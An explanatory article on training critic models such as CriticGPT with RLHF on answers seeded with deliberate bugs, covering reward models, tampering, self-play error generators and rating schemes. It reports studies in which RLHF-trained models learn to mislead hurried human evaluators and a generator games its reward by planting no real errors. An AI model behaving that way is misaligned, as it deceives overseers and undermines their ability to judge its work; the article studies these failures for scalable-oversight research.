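# Training critic models with RLHF on deliberately flawed inputs

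## What a critic model is and why one is trained

A critic model, or critic, is a language model that takes a question and an answer and writes a critique naming the answer's faults, usually as comments attached to quoted passages. People can consult the critique when they grade the answer, and developers can use the grades to train the next chat model. In June 2024, OpenAI announced CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that looks for mistakes in code written by ChatGPT. OpenAI trained it largely on answers to which people had deliberately added errors.

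*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024), the paper that introduced CriticGPT, illustrates the critic's work with a short programming task. The user asks for a Python function that opens the file at a given path but refuses any file outside the directory `/safedir`. ChatGPT's function converts the path to an absolute one and then uses `startswith()` to check that it begins with `/safedir`. CriticGPT quotes that line and says the check is insecure because a user could bypass it with symbolic links or a similarly named directory. It recommends `os.path.commonpath` or some stricter test.

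The comment is right about the fault. The function opens files in `/safedir_private`, which is outside `/safedir`, because their paths begin with the same eight characters. It also accepts a symbolic link (a file that points to another file) inside `/safedir`, even if the link points elsewhere on the disk. The suggested fix, `commonpath`, solves the first problem because it compares whole directory names, but the second remains unless the code also resolves links before comparing paths. Still, the comment shows a reader where to look. Without it, a reader could easily approve the function, since it runs and handles ordinary cases correctly.

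### Training on human ratings

A reviewer's oversight of this kind matters because developers train chat models on people's judgements of the models' answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the method to problems that are hard to specify. Nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but people can compare two answers and pick the better one.

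*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how InstructGPT was trained, a method that ChatGPT later built on. The developers first fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers written by contractors so that it would follow instructions. RLHF proper then takes three steps. First, people rank several outputs for the same prompt, which the InstructGPT contractors did for about 33,000 prompts. Second, a separate model, the reward model, learns from these rankings to predict which output people would prefer. It gives each output a single score and replaces the raters during training, which needs far more judgements than people could supply. Third, the model being trained, called the policy, writes new outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The usual algorithm in this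 early work is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much each update can change the policy. The developers can then collect new ratings of the improved policy's outputs and repeat the process.

Contractors preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. RLHF is now only part of the training that follows pretraining. Lambert discusses it alongside reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits domains where results can be checked, such as mathematics. Human ratings remain important where no such check exists.

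None of the three steps measures whether an answer is correct. The reward model learns what raters approve of. If raters approve the `startswith()` function, the reward model will score such functions highly, and the policy will write more of them. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), the post that announced CriticGPT, adds that the problem grows as models become more accurate, because their mistakes become subtler and harder for raters to spot.

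Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested what happens when a model is trained against imperfect judges. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer to a question about a long passage, and ten minutes to judge each program. In one experiment, the question-answering model was trained against a reward model built from ordinary users' votes comparing chatbots. Evaluators then approved its answers 9.4 percentage points more often, although its accuracy barely rose, and the share of wrong answers they accepted went from 46.7% to 70.2%. The programming experiment gave a similar result but is weaker evidence, because the reward was whether a program passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This stood in for evaluators who tended to write a couple of simple tests, but it meant that a model that learned to pass easy tests and fail hard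 ones was doing roughly what the reward encouraged. The experiments used small models and hurried judges, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other settings.

OpenAI's own training data point to the same weakness. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on a large set of ChatGPT answers, most of them not code, that one annotator had rated "flawless". When a critique claimed a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the critique, and 24% of the time found that it had identified something that substantially lowered the rating. When a second annotator re-rated "flawless" answers without critiques, the rating was similarly poor only 6% of the time. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the critic had already singled out the first group as suspect, which must account for some of the difference. But even the 6% figure means that a single annotator's "flawless" rating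 was sometimes badly wrong.

### Helping people to judge

Scalable oversight refers to methods that help people judge model outputs they could not judge reliably alone. Critics are one such method. Others include debate, in which models argue against each other before a human judge. The critic approach relies on the assumption that checking a claimed fault is easier than finding it. Few people reading the file function would think of `/safedir_private`, but anyone who can run Python can confirm the flaw in a minute once a critic's comment mentions it.

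Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, put the idea in terms of complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to solve and to check. Think of the human as someone who can carry out only short computations. If people must demonstrate the right answer, a model can learn only tasks that they can already do. If they merely rate answers, it can learn tasks whose solutions they can check. With a critic to help, they can pick out answers that meet a stronger condition:

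$$\exists\,\text{answer}\;\;\forall\,\text{critique}:\ \text{the person rejects the critique}$$

In words, there is an answer to which no critique is valid. The person only has to recognise a fault, not find it. The analogy assumes that the critic finds every fault and that the person never accepts a false one, but neither holds in practice. Saunders and colleagues also concede that some critiques may be no easier to assess than the answer was. Their example is a plan for solving climate change, where checking an objection could require answering difficult economic questions.

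A critic can let a person down by missing faults or by claiming faults that aren't there, and two standard measures keep these failures apart:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{real faults claimed}}{\text{all faults claimed}}\qquad\text{recall}=\frac{\text{real faults claimed}}{\text{all real faults}}$$

Suppose a program contains four faults, and a critique lists five, of which three are real. Its precision is 3/5 and its recall is 3/4. Listing every conceivable complaint raises recall but usually lowers precision. Precision is easier to estimate, because someone can check the claims one by one. Estimating recall requires a list of all the real faults, which nobody has for an ordinary answer.

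### Critics that imitate people

The critic of Saunders and colleagues is the closest predecessor of CriticGPT. It worked on topic-based summarisation, in which a model answers a question about one aspect of a passage with a summary of up to a paragraph. The team collected more than 6,000 questions and summaries on over 2,000 short stories, encyclopaedia entries and web articles. In one example, a story describes a quiet king who does all the work himself and turns out to be "Minecraft Steve". When asked about the setting, the model describes a medieval kingdom, and the critique points out that the story is set in a video game.

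The data was collected in rounds. Labellers first wrote questions and summaries, then wrote critiques of the model's summaries, each naming one specific problem. Later they also marked whether the model's own critiques were valid and helpful. After each round, the team trained one model on all the data collected so far. The model learned by imitation, with no reward for finding serious faults. Given the passage, question and summary, it learned to predict the critique a labeller had written.

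To see whether the critiques helped, the team asked labellers to write as many critiques of a summary as they could, with no time limit. Half worked alone, while the others also saw up to eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt and edit. The assisted labellers found about 50% more flaws. On summaries written by the model, they found something to criticise 78% of the time, compared with 54% for those working alone. The largest increase was in minor flaws, but they also found more major and critical ones.

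Even with a count like that, people may be accepting bad criticisms because they sound plausible. Saunders and colleagues therefore had labellers write some deliberately misleading summaries, each with a flaw that was hard to detect, and record the intended flaw. Other labellers then criticised these summaries.

| Result on the misleading summaries | Without help | With help |
| --- | --- | --- |
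| Intended flaw found | 27% | 45% |
| Critiques that the summary's writer judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

The first row is a form of recall, which could be measured because the writer had said in advance what the flaw was. The second row is precision, which barely changed, so the extra critiques were not mainly worthless, as judged by the people who had planted the flaws. Even with help, people missed more than half of the intended flaws, on a task that the team did not consider hard for humans.

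This critic had one odd property. It produced a critique even when the summary was perfect. In the training examples every critique followed the word "Yes", given in reply to the question whether the answer deserved any criticism, and the team supplied that "Yes" whenever it wanted a critique. Whether there was anything to criticise was a separate matter. For that they computed a critiqueability score from the probabilities that the model gave to the two possible replies:

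$$\text{critiqueability}=\frac{\Pr[\text{Yes}]}{\Pr[\text{Yes}]+\Pr[\text{No}]}$$

A helpfulness score, computed in the same way, estimated whether a finished critique was valid and useful. In one published sample, a summary had "principals" where it needed "principles", and its critiqueability score was 0.51. Critiques that gave the correct spelling scored as high as 0.73 for helpfulness, while one that proposed adding an "a" to the word scored 0.15. A labeller agreed with both judgements. The high score for a spelling correction may reflect a bias that Saunders and colleagues suspected, in which the helpfulness score favoured small complaints over severe ones. They also found signs that the models could detect problems that their critiques did not state.

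### What CriticGPT changed

McAleese and colleagues kept the basic setup, in which the model reads a question and an answer and writes a critique. They made three changes, each related to a limitation listed in the 2022 paper.

Training a critic with RLHF replaces imitation of labellers with reinforcement learning on ratings. A critic that imitates labellers is unlikely to write a critique that no labeller would have written, but one trained to get high ratings can in principle do so.

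McAleese and colleagues also built their training data around planted errors. They paid contractors to edit subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code, then had the same contractors rate critiques of that code. Saunders and colleagues had lacked an objective way to tell a good critique from a bad one, and labellers comparing two critiques agreed only about 75% of the time. Their 2022 study had also used deliberately misleading summaries, but to test whether critiques helped people find the flaws.

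The CriticGPT work also moved from summaries to real assistant data. Almost all of its questions and answers came from OpenAI's ChatGPT training pipeline, filtered for responses at least half Python code. Evaluation was now slow, and contractors with a median of five years' Python experience took around fifty minutes to write a typical critique by hand. The models were also larger, so we can't tell from comparing the two papers how much any single change contributed.

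Later work uses some of these parts without the others. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in psychology papers only to test AI reviewers. The best single system caught 71 and the worst 30, but Litvak did not count false alarms, so the result measures only recall. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026) keeps reinforcement learning but replaces human ratings of critiques with a reward based on how well another model completes its task after receiving the critique.

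The full CriticGPT procedure runs as follows:

1. Contractors plant errors in answers written by ChatGPT and describe each error as if they had caught it in review.
2. Language models write several critiques of each altered answer.
3. The contractor who planted the errors rates the critiques.
4. A reward model learns to predict the overall ratings.
5. PPO trains the critic to write critiques that the reward model scores highly.
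6. When the critic is in use, a search procedure makes it write additional comments and uses the reward model to choose among the resulting critiques.

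## Planting errors in the answers

OpenAI calls planting errors "tampering". The step is optional in McAleese and colleagues' procedure, but it supplied the large majority of their training data. Contractors inserted bugs into short answers, typically a few hundred tokens long, and wrote a separate explanation of each bug.

### A bug planted by hand

Here is an invented example. A user asks for the average of every run of `k` consecutive numbers in a list, and the model returns a correct function:

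```python
def moving_average(values, k):
    if k < 1 or k > len(values):
        return []
    total = sum(values[:k])
    means = [total / k]
    for i in range(k, len(values)):
        total += values[i] - values[i - k]
        means.append(total / k)
    return means
```

For `[2, 4, 6, 8]` and `k = 2` it returns `[3.0, 5.0, 7.0]`. The loop doesn't add up each run afresh. It keeps a running total, adds the number that enters the window and subtracts the one that leaves it. The contractor changes one index in that line:

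```python
        total += values[i] - values[i - k + 1]
```

The function now returns `[3.0, 4.0, 5.0]`. It still runs, the list has the right length and the first average is correct, so a careless test could miss the change. The contractor's description might read:

> The loop subtracts `values[i - k + 1]`, but the number leaving the window is `values[i - k]`, so averages after the first can be wrong. For `[2, 4, 6, 8]` with `k = 2`, the last average should be 7.0, not 5.0.

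The contractor also has to sample three critiques of the altered code from a current critic and confirm that at least one misses the bug. Suppose one critique is about the empty list returned for a bad `k`, another is about missing type hints, and the third identifies the wrong index. The bug passes because two of the critiques missed it. If all three had identified it, the contractor should have tried a subtler bug.

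This is a mild requirement. If a critic catches a bug with probability $p$ in each sample, and the samples are independent, the bug passes with probability

$$1-p^3$$

That is 88% for a bug the critic catches half the time and 27% for one it catches 90% of the time. OpenAI didn't strictly enforce the rule, but McAleese and colleagues report that collecting bugs in this adversarial way made them noticeably subtler and harder for both the research team and the critics to find.

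The check gets stricter as the critic improves. If a better critic raises $p$ from 0.5 to 0.9 for some kind of bug, most bugs of that kind stop passing and contractors must look for others. OpenAI updated the contractors' critic twice during data collection, so that much of the data was adversarial to ChatGPT and much to an early CriticGPT. McAleese and colleagues don't separate the effect of the updates from that of the check itself, but without the updates contractors could have kept planting bugs that the newer critics already caught. Those bugs would have been of little use for training, because when every critique finds a bug, raters can't learn much about which critique is better at finding it.

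### Why OpenAI did not rely on unmodified answers

OpenAI collected some ratings of critiques on ChatGPT's unaltered answers, but McAleese and colleagues give four reasons for also planting bugs. One is that many answers contain no severe fault, so critiques of them do little to improve a critic. Another is that when an answer does have an important fault and a critique leaves it out, the contractor may not notice. Planting solves both problems, at least for the planted bug, because the altered answer has a known fault and the person rating the critiques put it there.

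The other two reasons concern critiques that are hard to judge. A critique may make an obscure claim that the contractor can't verify, and style affects which critique people prefer, which can make a model look better than it is. Knowing the bug helps keep style from swaying the contractor, who has something definite to look for. It helps less with obscure claims. Suppose a critique of the averaging function finds the wrong index and adds that a running total loses precision on long lists of decimals. Knowing about the index doesn't help the contractor decide whether the second point is true, or whether it matters for this user.

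McAleese and colleagues could have taken known faults from an existing collection of buggy programs, but they altered ChatGPT's own answers to keep the code close to what a critic will read in practice. Critics they trained without tampered answers did much worse on the team's automated evaluations.

### Planted errors and natural ones

To evaluate critics, OpenAI held back some of the tampered answers as a set called Human Inserted Bugs. A second set, Human Detected Bugs, contains programming tasks from ChatGPT's ordinary labelling work in which the original rater gave the answer a low score and pointed out a clear problem. For both sets, contractors who rated critiques saw the description of the known bug.

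| | Human Inserted Bugs | Human Detected Bugs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source of the bug | A contractor's edit | ChatGPT's own mistake |
| Severity | Higher on average | Lower on average |
| Difficulty for people | Harder to catch | Easier to catch |
| Naturalness | Outside the natural distribution of model errors | Natural, but only errors that a rater noticed |

The judgement about difficulty is based on critiques that people wrote without help. Raters more often found these critiques comprehensive on the detected bugs than on the planted ones, which isn't surprising, since someone had already caught each detected bug once. Both sets therefore leave out the mistakes that ChatGPT made by itself and nobody noticed, where a critic would be most useful.

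McAleese and colleagues list the difference between planted and natural errors as a key limitation of their work. A contractor usually starts with code that mostly works and breaks part of it. A model can go wrong earlier, by misinterpreting the request or getting a library's behavior wrong, and then write a whole program based on that mistake. A critic trained mainly on planted errors may learn to miss natural ones, and CriticGPT did learn to omit types of error that contractors had rarely planted.

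A later benchmark, from *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (Choi, Kaya and colleagues, 2026), compares the two kinds on the same programming problems, each with unit tests and several faulty programs. In one version, annotators made one to four small edits to a correct human-written solution, much as OpenAI's contractors did but without the check against a critic. In two others, language models tried to solve the problems, and the team kept attempts that ran but failed a test. The smaller model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, tended to make errors with types and misuse libraries, while gpt-oss-20b more often mishandled edge cases and constraints in the task.

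Choi and colleagues then asked stronger models to repair the programs. Without seeing any test output, GPT-5.2 repaired 68% of the programs with planted bugs, but only 20% and 17% of the programs that the two models had got wrong by themselves. Part of the gap must arise because a program with a planted bug is a correct solution apart from a few edits, whereas a failed attempt may need rewriting, and GPT-5.2 solved fewer than half of these tasks from scratch. Repairing a program also differs from critiquing it. Still, the result is a reason not to treat OpenAI's finding that planted bugs are harder as a general rule. OpenAI had put its planted bugs through an adversarial check, and people had spotted all of its natural ones.

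*RealMath-Eval* found similar evidence outside code. It compared human and language model mistakes in mathematical reasoning, and found that the models' mistakes fall into tight, recurring clusters while people's are more scattered. The people weren't planting errors on purpose, so the comparison supports the general point that human and model mistakes differ, but is only limited evidence about tampering.

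### Training a model to plant the errors

McAleese and colleagues proposed training models to insert the bugs as a next step. They thought it quite plausible that the results would be closer to an assistant's usual output. It would also remove the need to pay people to invent bugs. But a model may rewrite a line and leave it correct, so some other test has to establish that there is an error, which a contractor who changes an index already knows.

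*SPC* (Self-Play Critic; Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) built such a test for mathematics. Two copies of the same 7-billion-parameter model play against each other. One, the "sneaky generator", turns correct steps of a solution into incorrect ones, and the other, the critic, judges single steps. The critic reads the problem, the solution so far and the latest step, writes a short analysis, and then labels the step correct or incorrect.

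Both models first learn their roles by imitation. The team used PRM800K, an OpenAI dataset in which people labelled the individual steps of model-written solutions. For the generator, GPT-4 explained how one might get from a correct step to an incorrect one, choosing among five types of error: faulty logic, miscalculation, a misunderstood condition, a wrong rule or formula, and a wrong approach. For the critic, a reasoning model wrote long critiques and a GPT-4 model shortened them. The team kept the 21,800 critiques whose verdicts agreed with the human labels.

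The game then goes as follows:

1. A separate model, the solver, writes a step-by-step solution that reaches the right answer, and the procedure picks one step at random.
2. The sneaky generator chooses an error type and rewrites that step.
3. The solver finishes the problem several times from the original step and several times from the altered one. The altered step counts as wrong only if the solver succeeds at least 75% of the time from the original and never from the altered version.
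4. The critic judges each altered step that passes this test.
5. If the critic calls the step incorrect, it receives a reward of +1 and the generator −1. If it accepts the step, the rewards are reversed.

An altered step that fails the test also counts against the generator. When the team left these failures out of the generator's training, the share of its altered steps that defeated the solver fell to 12.1%, from 21.5% before any self-play.

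A critic that saw only altered steps could win every game by answering "incorrect". Chen and colleagues therefore mixed in steps from correct solutions and rewarded the critic for accepting them. They also sampled four critiques of each altered step, so the training data could contain both a right and a wrong verdict on the same input. The critic reached 76.8% on ProcessBench after one round with these pairs, compared with 75.0% without them.

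ProcessBench consists of solutions by twelve language models in which people have marked the errors, so it tests the critic on natural mistakes. DeltaBench contains the long solutions of reasoning models. Chen and colleagues used equal numbers of correct and incorrect steps from each of these datasets and from PRM800K, so guessing would score about 50%.

| Score (%) | Before self-play | After round 1 | After round 2 |
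| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProcessBench, average | 70.8 | 76.8 | 77.7 |
| PRM800K, average | 71.0 | 72.8 | 75.8 |
| PRM800K, errors caught | 74.2 | 86.1 | 76.9 |
| PRM800K, correct steps accepted | 67.8 | 59.4 | 74.8 |
| DeltaBench, average | 54.9 | 58.8 | 60.5 |
| DeltaBench, errors caught | 64.0 | 49.3 | 52.8 |
| DeltaBench, correct steps accepted | 45.9 | 68.4 | 68.2 |

The averages rise throughout, but not always because the critic finds more errors. On DeltaBench, the critic caught fewer errors after self-play than before, and the whole gain came from accepting more correct steps. The improvement on ProcessBench also looks smaller next to the 75.2% that the reasoning model that supplied the critic's first examples scored with prompting alone. All these figures measure only the verdict, so a critic that correctly calls a step wrong but gives a bad reason gets the same score and reward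 as one that gives a good reason.

The success of the second round depended on which critic the generator played. The generator from round 1 fooled the newest critic only 13.2% of the time, and training on those games lowered the ProcessBench score from 76.8% to 72.0%. The team then had the same generator play the older critic, which it fooled 32.5% of the time. Training the original critic on the games from both rounds produced the 77.7% score.

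### What the success-rate test can get wrong

The test in step 3 measures whether a step ruins the solver's chances. This is a close but imperfect proxy for whether the step is wrong, because a correct step can also ruin them. If the altered step replaces a convenient factorisation with a correct but unwieldy expansion, and the solver fails at the algebra every time, the procedure would label the step incorrect. The critic would then lose a point for rightly accepting it.

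Luck can have the same effect. If the solver still has a 30% chance of success after a harmless change, it will fail four times in a row with probability $0.7^4$, or about 24%. With sixteen attempts, the probability falls below 1%. Such accidents are more worrying when training a generator than in a fixed dataset. Training rewards the generator for any step that passes the test and that the critic accepts, and a good critic will accept a correct step that passes the test by chance.

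The procedure probably errs more often in the other direction, though this does less damage. If the solver recovers from a mistake in even one attempt, its success rate is above zero and the procedure discards a genuine error. It also discards steps with invalid reasoning that don't affect the final answer. The errors that remain are those that reliably lead this particular solver to a wrong answer. That may be acceptable for training data, since the 75% and 0% thresholds are meant to exclude doubtful cases, but the critic gets little training on faults that leave the answer intact.

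*Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser version of the same idea. One model plays both a "polluter", which rewrites about a tenth of a correct solution, and an agent, which has to continue from the altered text and still reach the right answer. The polluter gets a reward whenever the agent fails. Whether the altered passage is strictly false would matter a great deal for training a critic, but it matters less here because the agent learns to recover and doesn't write critiques for anyone else.

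Work on factual claims shows that, without a proper check, a generator can learn to stop planting errors. In *Hallucination Self-Play*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a generator to write answers that a source document doesn't support, and a detector to spot them. The generator's reward was higher the less often the detector flagged its answer. With no other check, the generator drifted into writing answers that the document did support. The detector correctly flagged these only rarely, so the generator received high rewards. The team examined ten outputs by hand and found no unsupported claims.

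In response, the team gave the reward only if the known correct answer was absent or the text named something found in neither the question nor the document. The generator then began to produce refusals and empty remarks, which are neither right nor false, so the team added a penalty for those. With all the safeguards on, nine of ten sampled outputs contained a real error. Ten is a tiny sample, but the difference between none and nine is unlikely to be due to chance.

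### Planted bugs in code and proofs

For code, running the unit tests to see whether they fail is a more direct check than solver success, but a bug that makes tests fail isn't necessarily a good one. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, from December 2025, had one model both insert bugs into software repositories and repair them, and found that simply prompting for bugs produced superficial one-line changes. One of its alternatives turns the solver's failed repairs into new bugs, which are closer to natural errors because the model made them while trying to write correct code.

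Choi and colleagues studied whether a model trained to plant bugs keeps planting realistic ones. Their model alternates between inserting a bug into a correct program and repairing it. It earns a reward for inserting a bug when the program runs, fails at least one test, and can be repaired in some but not all of four attempts. As training went on, the bugs became harder, as intended. But they also drifted away from the mistakes people or models make in practice, and repair of human-made bugs first improved and then got worse. A test can show that a program is broken, but many of the edits that break a program are ones nobody would make by accident.

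To fix this, they anchored the training to 900 reference bugs from people and models. They gave the generator a bonus when its edits resembled the reference edits and mixed the reference bugs into the repair training. The average repair rate was 25.8% for the original model, 29.1% after ordinary self-play and 36.1% with both measures. Either measure alone gave at most 30.9%. Model-planted errors may therefore not be more natural than a contractor's, as hoped. A model may start closer to its own usual mistakes, but rewarding it for difficulty pulls it away from them. OpenAI's adversarial check presumably had some of the same effect on contractors.

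Realistic errors may not be enough, either. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) reports a case in which planted arithmetic errors covered nearly all the mistakes the trained model made by itself, yet the model still didn't learn to correct itself. Correcting one's own work is a different task from criticising someone else's, so the failure may not carry over to critics, but it does suggest that training can fail for reasons other than a poor match between planted and natural errors.

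There is a good case for updating whatever plants the errors. Yang and colleagues compared their trained generator with a frozen one, giving the detector equal training in both cases. The detector's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, started at 82.5 on a benchmark of eleven fact-checking tasks. With the frozen generator, it rose to 83.3 after one round and fell to 73.6 after two. With the trained generator, it rose to 83.8 and then 84.4. Chen and colleagues saw a similar fall when their generator was too weak for the critic. In an example from *SWE-growth* (2026), a trained bug injector produced a bug that a teacher model repaired in all four attempts and a student model in only two, so the student still had something to learn from the teacher. OpenAI's two updates of the contractors' critic served much the same purpose by hand.

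In formal mathematics, developers have mostly prompted a model to plant errors without training it to do so. *FormalRx* (2026) started from 17,000 pairs, each a mathematical statement in ordinary language with a correct translation into a formal one. Claude Sonnet 4 altered the translations so that they no longer matched the statements, and recorded each error's type and location with an explanation, much as OpenAI's contractors did. The pipeline dropped translations that didn't compile, because they don't test careful reading, which reduced 70,000 candidates to 56,000. A second model then checked that each planted error matched its label, which left 52,521, about three-quarters of the original candidates.

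*FormalRewardBench* (2026) planted errors in proofs written in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can verify. One incorrect proof of $n+0=n$ cites the rule for $0+n=n$, a slip that a reader could easily overlook. The benchmark uses these proofs to test reward models, not to train critics.

Most systems that learn to plant bugs in code train a model to repair them, and a repair needs no explanation that a person could check. *Peer Pressure* (2026), which trains attackers to write code with security flaws alongside the defenders that face them, likewise uses no human reviewer and confirms the flaws by execution. Planting errors may not even be necessary where execution can show whether code is wrong. *ExecuCritic* (2026) trains its critic on the mistakes a coding model is currently making, and uses hidden tests to identify the faulty programs. These errors are natural and change as the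 coder improves. But the tests return only pass or fail, so there is no written description of the fault like the one OpenAI's contractors relied on to rate critiques.

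## Rating critiques and training the reward model

After planting a bug, the contractor compares four critiques of the altered code, with a description of the bug available. Language models wrote three of them. The fourth, the gold critique, consists of the contractor's own descriptions of the planted bugs, which are much like the intended flaws that Saunders and colleagues asked writers of misleading summaries to record. The critiques are not labelled by source, but contractors can presumably recognise their own words, so the blinding mainly hides which model wrote each of the other three.

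Based on the token counts that McAleese and colleagues published, the collection had about 7,300 altered answers, each with three model critiques and a gold critique, and about 5,700 unaltered answers, each with four model critiques. Altered answers were therefore about 56% of the total, less than the "large majority" of training data that the team attributes to tampering. Gold critiques averaged 126 tokens, while model critiques of the same answers averaged 310.

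### The rating form

It is hard to give a single verdict on a critique that is partly right. If one critique correctly describes a serious bug but also makes a false claim, and another makes two minor complaints that are both true, a rater has to choose between the more useful critique and the one without errors. To separate these considerations, McAleese and colleagues had contractors rate each critique from 1 to 7 on six questions.

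| Question about the critique | Meaning of 1 | Meaning of 7 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does it point out the described bug? | Definitely missed | Definitely included |
| Does it miss any clear and severe problems? | Problems missing | All problems mentioned |
| Does it contain a nitpick? | No | Yes |
| Does it contain a fake problem? | No | Yes |
| How concise is it? | Very wordy | Very concise |
| How good is it relative to the others? | The worst | The best |

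The first question measures critique-bug inclusion (CBI), which contractors rate separately for each bug they planted, and the second measures comprehensiveness. A nitpick is a true complaint too small to be worth the reader's time, and a "fake problem" is a claimed fault that doesn't exist in the code.

On the first four questions, a 4 means "I'm unsure", so the scale records the contractor's confidence more than quantity. A critique with one invented fault and one with five can both get a 7. The form also has no question about real faults that a critique exaggerates. A contractor who notices one can call it a nitpick, call it fake, or account for it only in the overall rating.

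Contractors also wrote a rationale for their ratings. More experienced reviewers checked a random selection of tasks, covering 14% of the median contractor's work.

### What the reward model predicts

The reward model learns to predict the overall quality ranking rather than CBI. The critic is therefore rewarded for writing critiques that a contractor who knows about the planted bug prefers overall. CBI might also have seemed a natural choice of reward, since contractors plant bugs so that they know what a critique should find, and it was the team's main evaluation measure for most of the project.

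The overall rating should depend heavily, but not entirely, on whether the critique finds the bug. McAleese and colleagues told contractors to favour critiques that are accurate, comprehensive and concise, and that avoid nitpicks. They say the rating also reflects style and general usefulness. They publish no weights for these qualities, so a contractor has to decide how many nitpicks are as bad as a missed bug.

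A reward for CBI alone would have encouraged critics to list as many complaints as possible, because a longer list is more likely to include the planted bug. An overall rating weakens this incentive, since contractors can mark down a long list for its false or trivial items. But the reward then also reflects anything else that sways the contractor.

The bug description doesn't help contractors judge obscure claims about the rest of the code, so the reward for those claims depends on what the contractor knows. Contractors from the same pool who wrote critiques by hand sometimes lacked the domain knowledge that many tasks required, such as knowledge of particular Python libraries. OpenAI also acknowledges that its trainers sometimes make labelling mistakes after seeing invented faults. A contractor who hasn't noticed a natural error in ChatGPT's original code may also mistake a correct complaint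 about it for a fake problem.

The reward model has less information than the contractor. It must be able to score a critique from the question, the answer and the critique alone, because OpenAI later used it to rank critiques of ordinary answers, which come with no bug description. The contractor's knowledge of the bug affects it only through the ratings. To predict them well, it has to learn to tell from the code whether a complaint is right. Where it can't, it may rely on features that tend to accompany high ratings, such as length or tone.

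### From ratings to a score

McAleese and colleagues don't print the formula they used to train the reward model, but they describe their procedure as similar to ChatGPT's. The usual formula, which Ouyang and colleagues used for InstructGPT, works on pairs. Let $x$ be the question and answer together, $c_w$ the critique that the contractor ranked higher, $c_l$ the one ranked lower, and $r_\theta(x,c)$ the reward model's score for critique $c$. The loss, which training tries to minimise, is

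$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,c_w)-r_\theta(x,c_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ converts the difference between the scores into a probability that the contractor prefers $c_w$. The loss is small when the reward model gives that preference a high probability.

For an invented example, take the function for moving averages again, with its planted bug in the index of the number that the loop subtracts. Critique A identifies the wrong index but adds that the function crashes when `k` equals the length of the list. That claim is false, because in that case the loop doesn't run and the function returns a single average. Critique B complains about missing type hints and calls `means` a vague name. A contractor might rate them as follows:

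| Rating | Critique A | Critique B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Described bug included | 7 | 1 |
| All severe problems mentioned | 7 | 1 |
| Nitpick | 1 | 7 |
| Fake problem | 7 | 1 |
| Concise | 5 | 6 |
| Overall | 5 | 2 |

The loss uses only the overall ratings, which favor critique A. Suppose the reward model initially scores A at 0.2 and B at 0.8. The difference is −0.6, so the model gives A a 35% chance of being preferred, and the loss is 1.04. If training on many such pairs moves the scores to 1.5 and 0.1, the probability rises to 80% and the loss falls to 0.22.

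Training on this pair alone raises the score of A's false claim along with that of its correct one, because the reward model gives A a single score. The reward model needs other pairs to learn that false claims are bad. The gold critique can provide one. It mentions only the wrong index, so it differs from A mainly in lacking the false claim. If the contractor ranks it above A, that pair pushes the reward model toward scoring such claims lower.

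Four critiques give six pairs. Ouyang and colleagues processed all the pairs from one prompt together and averaged their losses, which for four critiques gives

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\frac{1}{6}\sum_{(w,l)}\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,c_w)-r_\theta(x,c_l)\big)$$

Shuffling the pairs into the dataset as separate examples caused the reward model to overfit after a single pass, because pairs from the same prompt are closely related.

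This loss ignores how strongly the contractor preferred one critique. Overall ratings of 5 and 2 have the same effect as 5 and 4. Lambert describes a variant from Llama 2, Meta's 2023 language model, that subtracts a margin based on the ratings:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,c_w)-r_\theta(x,c_l)-m\big)$$

With $m=5-2=3$, the final scores in the example would give a loss of 1.78 instead of 0.22, and training would keep pushing them apart. Meta removed the margin for Llama 3 after its benefits diminished, and the most common practice is still to ignore the size of the preference.

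With or without the margin, adding the same number to both scores leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss constrains only the differences between scores for critiques of the same answer. In practice, the scores were also useful for comparing critiques of different answers. McAleese and colleagues used them to decide which ChatGPT answers people should review first, and found that the highest-scoring critiques were more likely to have caught a real problem and less likely to have invented one.

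Contractors typically rated their own gold critiques higher than independent raters did, although they occasionally judged a model's critique to be more helpful or comprehensive than their own. The gold critique appears in three of the six pairs from each altered answer, so inflated ratings could reverse the order in a fair number of close cases. They could also teach the reward model to overvalue short critiques, since gold critiques average less than half the length of the models'. McAleese and colleagues report the inflation but not its effect on the trained critic.

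### Elo scores

McAleese and colleagues compared critics using Elo ratings, based on how often critiques from one source beat those from another on a given question. A critique that scores 2 for comprehensiveness beats one that scores 1, even though both miss serious problems. The team relied on these comparisons because people rate more consistently within one comparison than across different tasks.

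If two critics have Elo ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the probability that a contractor prefers A's critique is

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

This is the function $\sigma$ from the reward model's loss on a different scale, applied to a critic instead of a single critique. Equal ratings mean an even chance, and a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. On natural bugs that a rater had already caught, for example, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 62.8% of the time. That corresponds to a lead of

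$$400\,\log_{10}\frac{0.628}{0.372}\approx 91\ \text{points}$$

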